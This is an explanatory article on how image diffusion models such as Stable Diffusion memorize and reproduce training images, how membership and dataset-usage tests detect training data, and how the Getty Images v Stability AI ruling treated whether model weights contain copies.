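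Most studies since 2022 use a copy-detection score called SSCD. A network trained to recognize edited copies turns a generated image and a training image into vectors, and the score is the dot product of the two. Researchers usually treat a score above 0.5 as a likely copy. SSCD finds copies with changed parts better than pixel distance does, but it can also flag images that aren't copies. In one test of a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, some outputs scored as high as 0.65, but researchers who looked at them found no copies.

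### Extracting images from Stable Diffusion 1.4

Most later work builds on an experiment by Nasr and colleagues. They used CLIP vectors to find near-duplicates among Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images, which they put at 160 million (LAION's own count was about 600 million). They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, or 175 million pictures in total.

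The researchers looked for prompts that kept giving nearly the same picture with different seeds, then compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within 0.15. They also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and counted 109 near copies, including some that the distance rule had missed. (The paper puts the extra images at 13, which would make 107.)

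One of the copied images was the Wikipedia portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. The model's version was only 0.031 away from the original. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

About one in 3,700 of the 350,000 captions led to a copy under the strict rule, and about one in 3,200 did when judged by eye. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose captions that were especially likely to produce copies and tried each one 500 times, which is very different from typing a new description. Dividing the number of copies by the 175 million generated pictures wouldn't give that rate either, since a memorized caption can produce the same copy hundreds of times.

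The 94 images are also an incomplete list of what the model memorized. The 350,000 captions belong to about 0.2% of the training images, by the researchers' count, and the distance rule misses many partial copies. The researchers separately tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual training images and recovered none. So a photograph that appeared once was probably much safer from extraction than one with a hundred copies, but the experiment can't rule out that the model memorized some images that appeared only once.

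### Partial copies and ordinary prompts

A model can also copy an object or background from a training image without copying the rest. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, looked for this kind of copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They count an output as replicated content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip or crop.

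Researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from 9,000 randomly chosen LAION captions and compared them with 12 million training images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on SSCD, a measure of image similarity, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among these. In one case, the model reproduced a room with a sofa and changed only the painting on the wall. When the researchers added a phrase common in canvas print listings to unrelated prompts, the model reproduced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

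None of the 9,000 pictures matched the image its caption came from. The copied content came from other training images. So even if Ines types her caption and gets an unfamiliar kiosk, the model might still reproduce her photograph in response to another prompt.

The best available figure for ordinary use comes from Somepalli, Singla and colleagues' *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023). They ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the results with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 pictures, or 1.2%, had a similarity score above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the dataset and probably missed some copies, so the true rate could be higher or lower. It would also include partial copies that Nasr and colleagues' rule excludes.

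### Repeated images and distinctive captions

In theory, a diffusion model should memorize everything. Buchanan and colleagues give the formula for the network with the lowest possible training loss. Its estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

x̂₀ = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ

wᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖xₜ − √aₜ · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)) )

The weights sum to 1, and the largest goes to the training image most likely to have produced the noisy picture xₜ. Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, with values 1 and −1. If the noisy value is 0.3 when aₜ is 0.36, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and the estimate is 0.27. If it is still 0.3 when aₜ has risen to 0.81, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the estimate is 0.89. As the noise disappears, one weight approaches 1 and generation ends on that training image.

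Real networks usually stay well short of this ideal because their size and training time are limited. Buchanan and colleagues trained models on synthetic data to find out when memorization takes over. They compared the loss of a model that memorizes as many images as it can with the loss of one that has learned the general pattern. The model size at which memorizing gave the lower loss closely predicted when trained models began to memorize.

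Memorizing a repeated image lowers the training loss more than memorizing a unique one, because the loss counts every copy. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, although they designed their search to find such images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, removing 5,275 near-duplicates from 50,000 images reduced the number extracted by 23%, from 1,280 to 986, so duplication wasn't the only cause of memorization.

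Captions also affect which training images a model reproduces. In a subset of 8 million LAION images, Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 pictures that each had at least 250 near-identical copies. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced some of these pictures, but only those whose copies also had similar captions.

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images with different kinds of captions. Copying was lowest when every image had the same caption and highest when each had its own caption from a captioning model. Captions made of random words fell in between. A caption seems to help the model retrieve an image, especially when it is both distinctive and related to what the image shows. Copying increased further when the researchers trained the text encoder along with the U-Net.

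Another experiment separated the effect of repeating images from that of repeating captions. Repeating an image more often increased copying when the caption stayed the same, but reduced it when each repeat had one of 20 different captions. So four hundred reposts of Ines's photograph under her original caption would put it at greater risk of being copied than four hundred reposts that each had their own caption.

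These experiments repeated images far more than most of Stable Diffusion's training did. Fine-tuning on a set of 10,000 images used each one about 160 times, not counting deliberate duplicates. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which conditions encourage copying, but not about how often the released models copy.

### What the text encoder contributes

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1 always returns 77 vectors, however short the prompt. The program adds an end marker after the words and fills the remaining places with copies of that marker, called padding. When OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, it used only the vector at the end marker to represent the whole caption. Stable Diffusion receives all 77 vectors, so a short prompt gives it that summary dozens of times.

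In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether this repetition encourages copying in version 1.4. They started with 500 suspected prompts that Webster had published. He had labeled 345 of them as producing some kind of copy, but only 86 as producing near-identical copies of the intended image. Kim and No added 372 prompts from another collection, requiring that every output from ten different seeds score at least 0.5 against the same training image.

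For each of these 458 prompts, they changed some of the text vectors and measured how similar the new picture was to the one the model usually produced.

| Change to the text vectors | SSCD similarity to the usual picture |
|---|---|
| Blank the first end marker | 0.95 |
| Blank the prompt's words | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank the first end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

Blanking the padding almost eliminated the copies, while blanking the words left much of the picture in place. The words still matter, because CLIP has already combined their meaning into the vectors for the end marker and the padding, and the model relies mostly on those vectors for the memorized caption.

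Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads prompts with a different, neutral token and makes far fewer exact copies. Kim and No consider the padding the main reason, while Somepalli and colleagues credit the removal of duplicates from the training data. Versions 1.4 and 2.1 differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which change matters more. Changing the padding in version 1.4 does reduce copying, which supports Kim and No's explanation of how a prompt triggers a copy. Testing whether padding also affects what a model memorizes would require retraining version 1.4 with only the padding changed.

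The prompt's influence also seems to pass through a small part of the U-Net. Each cross-attention layer runs several computations in parallel, called heads. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head's attention changed when they replaced the prompt with an empty one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorized prompts produced unusually large changes in a few heads, mainly in the first four cross-attention layers.

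Turning down the three most affected heads in each of those layers made the outputs much less similar to the training images. Turning down the three least affected heads had almost no effect, and turning down three random heads had a moderate effect. Lian and colleagues describe the most affected heads as the main drivers of memorization. The experiment shows that these heads are needed to reproduce the picture from its caption, but information about it could still be stored elsewhere in the network.

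### Copies without a prompt

Memorized pictures can appear even without a prompt. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added some noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, without a prompt. Most pictures drifted into something else, but occasionally the process settled on one scene and kept returning to it, even after noise had hidden nearly all of it.

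One run of 10,000 cycles began with an ImageNet photograph. The model settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a room with a white couch. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites, where sellers paste different artworks onto the same background. Somepalli and colleagues had already traced the same two scenes to duplicated LAION images. The furniture stayed fixed while the artwork on the wall kept changing, as one would expect if the model had learned the room from hundreds of listings with different pictures in it.

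Sharma and Martiniani also recovered training images from a small pixel-space model trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect doesn't depend on an autoencoder. Users of the method can't choose which image it produces. Some runs also settled on blank or patterned pictures, so a stable scene is only a candidate copy until someone finds the original.

These results make it harder to attribute memorization to the text encoder alone. Captions are effective prompts for reproducing memorized images, but the denoising network can generate at least some of those images without any text.

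### Typical images come first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models memorize typical examples before odd ones, though one might expect the reverse because odd examples don't fit the general pattern. They trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings of symbols, built from parts whose frequency they controlled. The models reproduced strings made of common parts earlier in training than strings with rare ones.

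They repeated the test with 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled with 40 attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". By the end, 29.2% of the model's outputs were copies, compared with 98% when they used only 1,000 photographs. In both cases, the model first reproduced faces with common combinations of attributes.

Before the models produced full copies, they produced common features too often. A search for complete copies at this stage would find little, even though the models were already reusing fragments of their training data.

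Removing duplicates therefore doesn't protect every image equally. If Ines's photograph looks like thousands of other harbor pictures, a model might memorize it sooner than a more unusual one. But these models trained on very small collections for a long time, and a model trained on hundreds of millions of images may never memorize the typical ones. The result also concerns only the order in which models memorize images. Detecting whether a model trained on an image is a separate question, and Nasr and colleagues found that unusual images were the easiest to detect.

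### Reducing memorization

Developers can reduce copying by removing near-duplicates from the training data and varying the captions. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) lists several ways to vary captions, such as choosing among 20 machine-written captions for each image or occasionally replacing a caption with random words. When images were heavily duplicated in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments, varied captions reduced copying but made FID moderately worse.

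A stronger method, differentially private training, provides a mathematical privacy guarantee by limiting how much any single image can change the weights and adding noise to each update. But when Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with a very loose privacy setting.

Changing how an existing model generates pictures takes less computation than retraining it. Kim and No replaced the padding with exclamation marks and blanked the remaining end marker. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, instead monitored how much the latent changed at each step. A memorized caption makes the prediction with the prompt very different from the one without it, and guidance multiplies that difference, so the latent changes by an unusual amount. Their program estimates the normal range from 50 ordinary prompts and pulls the latent back when it leaves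 that range.

The table combines results from the two papers, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The similarity scores measure how closely each new picture matches the copy the model would otherwise have produced.

| Method | Similarity (Kim and No) | Seconds per picture (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1.74 |
| Add random words to the prompt | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| Optimize the prompt's vectors | 0.51 | 2.47 |
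| Adjust attention to the prompt | 0.09 | 2.88 |
| Replace the padding and blank the end marker | 0.08 | not tested |
| Optimize the starting noise | not tested | 50.47 |
| Keep the latent in its normal range | not tested | 1.76 |

Adding random words and optimizing the prompt's vectors both gave very uneven results, so some prompts still produced the same copy even when the average was near 0.5. Adjusting attention worked well against copying, but both teams found that it made the pictures worse. Kim and No's change had little effect on pictures from 1,500 ordinary prompts, lowering the average score for visual appeal from 5.47 to 5.42 and the match with the prompt from 0.35 to 0.34.

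Huang and colleagues tested their method on Webster's 500 prompts, and none of the resulting pictures scored above 0.5. That is an excellent result for known cases, but a picture that scores 0.45 could still contain a copied object. They also set the detector to flag about 1% of ordinary prompts, and the program then unnecessarily alters the pictures they produce.

Such methods do not change the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply them to every request, but anyone who downloads the model can skip them.

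### How many images it takes to imitate someone

A model can learn to draw a person or paint in an artist's style without memorizing any one picture. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) calls this imitation and estimates how many training images it requires. Imitation has to work across different prompts and seeds, so it differs from the memorization that repeated copies of one photograph encourage.

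The direct way to find the number would be to train many models, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single person or style. They instead compared people and styles within existing models, Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. Their four lists each had 400 names, of celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.

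For each name, they searched the LAION captions and checked the matching images with a recognition program, because only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name showed the person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and scored how closely these resembled the training images. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training images and looked for the point where the scores jumped.

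The jump came at 200 to 600 images, depending on the model and on whether the names were people or styles. Van Gogh, with about 213,000 images, is far above that range. Given the name of a local politician with only a dozen press photographs, Stable Diffusion would probably draw someone else.

The estimate is an average across faces or styles, not a limit that protects a particular person. It assumes that all faces are about equally easy to learn and that every image helps equally. The counts also cover the whole dataset, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 was trained on only part of it, so the model may have needed fewer images than the counts suggest. Fame could also distort the result, because people with many pictures in LAION probably had many in the private collection that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Part of the jump may come from a text encoder that had already learned their names.

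## Testing whether a given image was in the training set

Most training images can't be extracted, so Ines can't tell from a failed extraction whether a company trained on her photograph. Membership inference tests for a weaker trace, such as a slightly lower error on the model's training images. Researchers call these images members and all others non-members.

### From the loss to a score

For the basic test, Ines computes the training loss on her photograph's latent z, with her caption y and random noise ε at level t:

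loss score = ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

She repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results. If the average is below a chosen threshold, the test classifies the photograph as a member. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (*CDI*, 2024) average five draws at noise level 100 of 1,000. They explain that the task is too easy for every picture at noise levels below about 50 and too hard at levels above about 300.

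Some pictures are also easier to denoise than others. A clear sky may have a lower loss than the kiosk even if only the kiosk was in the training set. The loss varies with the random noise too, and this variation can be larger than the difference between members and non-members.

SimA, a test from Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, leaves out the added noise. It gives the network the clean latent, labels it as noisy at level t, and measures how much noise the network predicts:

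SimA score = ‖ε̂(z, t)‖

A low score suggests that the image was in the training set. In the theory of memorization, the ideal network estimates the clean picture as a weighted average of nearby training images. This average is close to the image itself if the image was in the training set, so the network predicts little noise. The average is farther from a new image.

In the earlier example with two one-pixel training images, 1 and −1, at a level where aₜ is 0.81, the ideal network predicts noise of size 0.23 for the member 1 and 0.88 for a new image with value 0.5. But it predicts 0 for a new image with value 0, halfway between the two training images, so that image looks like a member. Rao and colleagues argue that such midpoints are rare among real pictures, because averaging two photographs seldom gives a realistic one.

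Two older tests also compare the network's predictions. PIA takes the noise the network predicts for the clean picture, adds it to the picture, and checks whether the network predicts the same noise again. SecMI moves the picture a step along the denoising path and back, then measures how far it ends up from where it started.

All these tests require choosing the network's input and noise level and reading its raw prediction. Anyone can do this with open weights, but it isn't possible through a website that returns only finished pictures.

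### Why a high AUC may not be enough

The true-positive rate is the share of training images (members) that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other images (non-members) that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC (also written AUROC). The AUC equals the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

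Suppose a test scores 100 members and 100 non-members. It rates ten of the non-members, all plain blue skies, as more likely to be members than any real member, and the other 90 as less likely. The test has a high AUC of 0.90, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives is zero, because any threshold that catches even one member also flags all ten skies, which are 10% of the non-members.

Suppose Ines applies this test to an archive of 10,000 photographs, of which a company trained on 100. A threshold that catches all 100 also flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990 photographs. If the test flags her kiosk photograph, the chance that the company trained on it is 100 in 1,090, or about 9%.

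Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. A positive result is strong evidence that an image was in the training set if the true-positive rate is 30%, because the test then flags training images 30 times as often as other images, but it is almost no evidence if the true-positive rate is 1.3%.

### What the autoencoder changes

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that the encoder weakens tests based on how the model responds to a slightly altered picture. They say the encoder smooths away much of the alteration and the added noise hides the rest.

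Rao and colleagues tested pixel-space and latent models on CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images from the training set and 25,000 from outside it for each model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the basic loss test identified 23.8% of the training images in the pixel-space model but only 7.6% in the latent one. Averaging a SimA-style score over 30 noisy copies of each image identified 44.6% and 41.7%, nearly closing the gap. So the latent model still held traces of its training images, but the basic loss test was bad at detecting them.

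Smoothing fine detail before comparing images had helped with pixel-space models, but it lowered the AUC of the loss test from 0.83 to 0.73 on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on COCO, according to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025). This was the second study by the same Vanderbilt University team, published in November 2025. The team started from the observation that earlier methods of model inversion, the recovery of training images from a model, had worked poorly on latent models. Membership inference is a first step toward inversion, and the team tried to improve it by using the decoder.

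### Regions that the decoder stretches

The same small change in a latent can change the decoded picture a lot or a little, depending on where the latent is. Suppose a latent has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a picture has only two pixels. Near the latent of Ines's kiosk, raising z₁ by 0.01 changes the first pixel by 0.04, and raising z₂ by 0.01 changes the second pixel by 0.005. A square of latent space 0.01 on each side therefore becomes a 0.04 by 0.005 rectangle in pixel space, with twice the area. Near the latent of a foggy sea, the same square might become a 0.01 by 0.005 rectangle, with half the area.

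The general formula collects these rates of change in a matrix J:

G = JᵀJ

stretching = √det(G)

For the kiosk, J has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so G has 16 and 0.25, and the stretching is √(16 × 0.25) = 2. A real latent has thousands of numbers, so the full calculation would take too long. Rao and colleagues instead estimated the stretching from the 20 directions in which it is greatest.

They sorted pictures into four equal groups by how much the decoder stretches the region around each one, then ran SimA on each group. Members were generally easier to identify in the groups with more stretching. The differences were large for CIFAR-10 and small for the CelebA portraits, which the decoder stretches almost equally. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the pictures with the most stretching also tended to have a lot of fine detail, so Ines's tiled kiosk might be easier to identify as a member than her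 photograph of fog.

The same idea applies to the individual numbers in one latent. The diagonal of G measures how strongly each number affects the picture, and its entries are 16 for z₁ and 0.25 for z₂. For each picture, Rao and colleagues dropped the 40% of latent numbers with the least effect and computed the membership score from the rest. This improved all four tests they tried, on all six datasets, while dropping a random 40% usually made the results worse. The table shows the change for SimA.

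| Training images | Diffusion model | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.89 → 0.91 | 19.9% → 24.6% |
| CelebA | trained from scratch | 0.85 → 0.88 | 11.1% → 17.0% |
| ImageNet | trained from scratch | 0.70 → 0.73 | 3.9% → 7.8% |
| Pokémon drawings | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned | 0.94 → 0.95 | 20.4% → 52.0% |
| COCO | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned | 0.94 → 0.97 | 29.8% → 49.4% |
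| Flickr photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned | 0.70 → 0.74 | 2.6% → 3.5% |

Rao and colleagues report gains of 1 to 4 percentage points in AUROC and 1 to 32 points in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The 32-point gain comes from the Pokémon set, which had only 416 training pictures.

The connection is surprising because the decoder plays no part in training the diffusion model. Rao and colleagues attribute it to how the autoencoder rearranges the data. The experiments show a consistent correlation, but detailed pictures could also be easier to identify for reasons unrelated to stretching.

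None of the six tests looked for images from Stable Diffusion's original training. In the fine-tuned models, "member" means a picture from the small fine-tuning set. The ImageNet model used Stable Diffusion's pre-trained autoencoder, but the team trained its diffusion network from scratch. The networks were also trained on their pictures many times, with 2,048 passes over CIFAR-10 and 512 over CelebA, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 processed each picture about twice in its final phase.

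### Repetition and unfair comparisons

Membership inference succeeds more often when a model has made more passes over its training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found this in its CIFAR-10 experiments. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on 10,000 Flickr photographs. After about 32 passes, its test had an AUC of 0.92 and identified 35% of the training images at a 1% false positive rate. After 64 passes, the AUC was 0.99 and the test identified 88%.

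Many published successes therefore overstate how well a test would work on a large pre-trained model. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) calls this flaw over-training and identifies a second one, dataset shift. Earlier studies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took members from LAION and non-members from COCO. The two collections look different, so a test can separate them without detecting anything about training. Photographs taken after a model's release are certain to be non-members, but a test could also tell them apart by their newer cameras and subjects.

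Liang and You's CopyMark benchmark also uses LAION images that were not in the training set for comparison. On this benchmark, membership test results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell almost to the level of guessing.

| Test | AUC, COCO non-members | AUC, LAION non-members | True positives at 1% false positives, COCO | True positives at 1% false positives, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.70 | 0.52 | 28.9% | 1.3% |
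| PIA | 0.76 | 0.54 | 31.2% | 1.3% |

They also trained an image classifier to separate members from non-members without querying Stable Diffusion. When the non-members came from COCO, it flagged 90% of new members and 12% of new non-members as members. Testing membership should be impossible without the model, so this result mostly reflects differences between the image collections. When the non-members came from LAION, the classifier flagged 46% of members and 39% of non-members, which suggests that a small difference remained between the two groups.

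Results were also weak on models other than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liang and You tested CommonCanvas-XL, which has SDXL's architecture, and Kohaku-XL, a version of SDXL fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. Each was trained for one pass over its images, and SecMI and PIA had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't make training images easy to identify.

Later tests do somewhat better. SimA reached an AUC of 0.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using filtered LAION images as non-members, and identified 3.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate. But in the same comparison, the basic loss test had an AUC of 0.37. A result that far below 0.5 means the model denoised its training images worse than new ones, which training can't explain. The members and non-members probably still differed in how hard they were to denoise, which also makes SimA's 0.64 less convincing.

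Cha and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with 6,400 members and 6,400 non-members whose captions matched their images about equally well. Their test, LoFIT, checks whether a different caption would help the model. The network predicts the noise in the same noisy latent twice, once with the original caption and once with another. If r is the error of the first prediction and δ is the change from the first prediction to the second, then

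v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖

Suppose r is (0.2, −0.1) and δ is (−0.3, 0.4). Then r · δ is −0.10, ‖δ‖ is 0.5, and v is −0.2. The negative sign means that moving the prediction slightly toward the one for the other caption would reduce the error. Training has already fitted the model to a member's own caption, so this move should help less for members. LoFIT averages v over several captions and noise levels, and a higher average suggests a member.

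On pre-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoFIT had an AUC of 0.60, the best of the eight tests compared, while the basic loss test had 0.53. At a 5% false positive rate, LoFIT identified 10.1% of the training images. If Ines thought beforehand that her photograph had a 50% chance of being in the training set, a positive result would raise that to about 67%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 49%. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* also warns that a negative result doesn't prove that an example was absent from the training set.

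LoFIT also needs the caption used in training, which Ines may not know. When Cha and colleagues replaced the original captions with machine-written ones, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64 on the fine-tuned Flickr model and was 0.55 on pre-trained Stable Diffusion.

SD-MIA, a test by Qi and colleagues, works on closed models because it needs only the pictures they generate. It rewrites the original photograph's caption in several ways, generates pictures from each version, and compares them with the photograph. If the model trained on the photograph, the pictures should stay closer to it as the wording changes. In Cha and colleagues' comparison, SD-MIA had an AUC of 0.57 and identified 11.2% of training images at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more than LoFIT did.

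### Pooling evidence over many images

A photographer or picture agency often wants to know whether a company used a whole collection, so weak evidence about each picture can be combined. Suppose members score half a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC is only about 0.64. But with 70 members and 70 non-members, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/70), or about 0.17 standard deviations. The expected difference is about three times the standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce.

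Dubiński and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Copyrighted Data Identification. The owner supplies published images that the company may have used, and unpublished images of the same kind. The method then works in four steps:

1. Run several membership tests on every image, including PIA, SecMI and three new ones.
2. Set aside some images from each group, and use the rest to train a small scoring model that combines the test results.
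3. Score the images that were set aside.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the published images score significantly higher than the unpublished ones.

With as few as 70 images, the method could detect with more than 99% confidence that a collection had been used in training. It also worked when the developer had trained on only part of the collection. On the same kinds of models, the best earlier single-image test detected an average of 2.2% of training images at a 1% false positive rate.

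These were latent diffusion models and diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet or COCO, not Stable Diffusion with its original training set. Seventy images may be far too few for a model that saw each picture only once or twice. If the AUC were 0.54, like PIA's in the fair comparison, reaching the same three standard errors would take about 900 images in each group, by the simple calculation above. A better combination of tests could lower that number.

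The unpublished images may also differ from the published ones in ways unrelated to training. If Ines published her sharpest photographs and kept the blurry ones private, the t-test might detect the difference in sharpness. This is dataset shift again, and pooling makes it worse because a larger sample makes even a small irrelevant difference statistically significant.

In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) use generated images as non-members, which avoids the need for unpublished ones. An image generator makes a variation of each picture in the collection. To test a diffusion model, they use a different type of generator, because diffusion models denoise pictures made by other diffusion models unusually easily. They also pass the original pictures through the generator's autoencoder, so that both groups have the same compression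 flaws.

Their method estimates what share of the collection the developer used. Across five models trained on ImageNet, one of them a diffusion model, the average error was mostly below 10 percentage points. But every collection in the tests was at least partly used, so an owner would first need another method, such as Copyrighted Data Identification, to establish that the developer used any of the pictures. Even then, Ines would learn only about her collection as a whole, and the company could have left out the kiosk picture.

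## Whether the weights contain copies of the training images

If someone can get a photograph out of a model with a short prompt, the weights must contain information about that photograph. Whether this makes the weights file a copy of the photograph depends partly on technical facts and partly on what the law means by "copy". The usual argument that the weights contain no copies starts from the file's size.

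### The capacity argument

For Stable Diffusion 1, the argument goes like this:

1. The U-Net has 860 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.7 gigabytes.
2. The English part of LAION-5B, which the developers used for the first training phase, has about 2.3 billion pictures.
3. Dividing 1.7 gigabytes among 2.3 billion pictures leaves about 0.75 bytes, or 6 bits, for each.
4. A recognizable photograph needs far more than 6 bits, so the model can't store all the pictures.

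Thomas Brox, an expert witness in the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, reached the same conclusion from different figures. His evidence appears in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). All of LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. The file size matches 860 million weights at four bytes each.

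The share per picture is small even with different figures. Storing each weight in four bytes instead of two would double it to 1.5 bytes. Keeping two bytes per weight but counting only the 600 million or so pictures in version 1.4's last selection would raise it to about 3 bytes.

A model doesn't have to store each picture from scratch, because its weights already capture what kiosks and harbors generally look like, and the prompt supplies some information too. But 6 bits can single out only one of 64 alternatives, and far more than 64 different photographs would fit the caption "Kiosk at Varnes, low tide". Even 3 bytes can single out only one of about 17 million, while a harbor with eight boats, each in one of ten positions, has 100 million possible arrangements.

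So the model can't have stored the whole collection, but it could still have stored any particular picture, because 0.75 bytes per picture is only an average and the network doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. At 16 bits per number, the latent of a 512-by-512 picture takes 32,768 bytes. If the U-Net's weights held only such latents, they would have room for about 52,000. The 94 pictures that researchers extracted from version 1.4 under a strict distance rule would need 3.1 megabytes, or about 0.2% of the file. Storing them would reduce the average space for every other picture by about a thousandth of a byte.

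Training can easily produce this kind of imbalance. According to a technical primer that both sides in the Getty case accepted, each update combines the changes that all the pictures in a batch would produce, so the rest of the batch can outweigh a single picture. The weights move most consistently when many pictures would change them in the same way. Four hundred reposts of Ines's photograph would have that effect, while a picture that appeared once would have little influence.

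### What "compressed" refers to

In latent diffusion, the encoder compresses each picture separately into a latent, and no step of training copies that latent into the weights. The word "compressed" in descriptions of the method refers to this encoding, though it can suggest that the model is a very small archive of its training set.

The latents of the training images wouldn't fit in the U-Net's weights. For 2.3 billion images at 512 by 512 pixels, the latents would take up about 75 terabytes, which is 44,000 times the size of the U-Net at two bytes per weight.

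The network may still have memorized a picture, but you couldn't find it by opening the file and looking for a block of numbers that belongs to it. Lian and colleagues traced much of the copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a few attention heads, but those heads also process every other prompt.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty accused Stability AI of scraping millions of photographs from its websites to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped most of its copyright case shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts Getty had used to produce the allegedly infringing pictures.

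Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

Getty argued that it didn't need to show that the weights stored or reproduced its photographs, and it did not claim that they did. Stability AI had copied the training pictures onto rented computers and repeatedly exposed the weights to them, and Getty argued that doing this in the UK would have infringed its copyright. It relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge had written that an article becomes infringing because of how someone makes it, and that it doesn't have to retain the copy. Getty also warned that if its argument failed,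 companies could avoid UK copyright by training abroad and importing the result.

Stability AI replied that an "article" must be a physical object and that an infringing copy must, at some point, contain a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first argument because people now store electronic copies in the cloud, and she saw no reason to think Parliament wanted to leave those unprotected. She accepted the second argument. The chip in *Sony v Ball* had briefly contained a copy, but in her view Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She wrote that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

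This sentence has less force than a ruling that AI models don't contain their training data, though people often cite it as one. Getty had conceded the point and offered no evidence that the model had memorized any of its photographs. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to training images. They also agreed that the weights don't directly store the pixel values of billions of training images, but the model could still have memorized a few hundred of them in another form. The technical primer describes networks that use most of their weights for general patterns and some for individual images.

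Ines could therefore bring a different case if she could extract her kiosk picture from the weights. She could argue that they do contain a copy, and she could rely on the ruling that an article can be intangible. Smith also found, in case a higher court disagreed with her on the law, that downloading the model into the UK counts as importing it, and that there may have been millions of downloads. Using the model through Stability AI's website doesn't count as importing it, because the weights stay on servers abroad.

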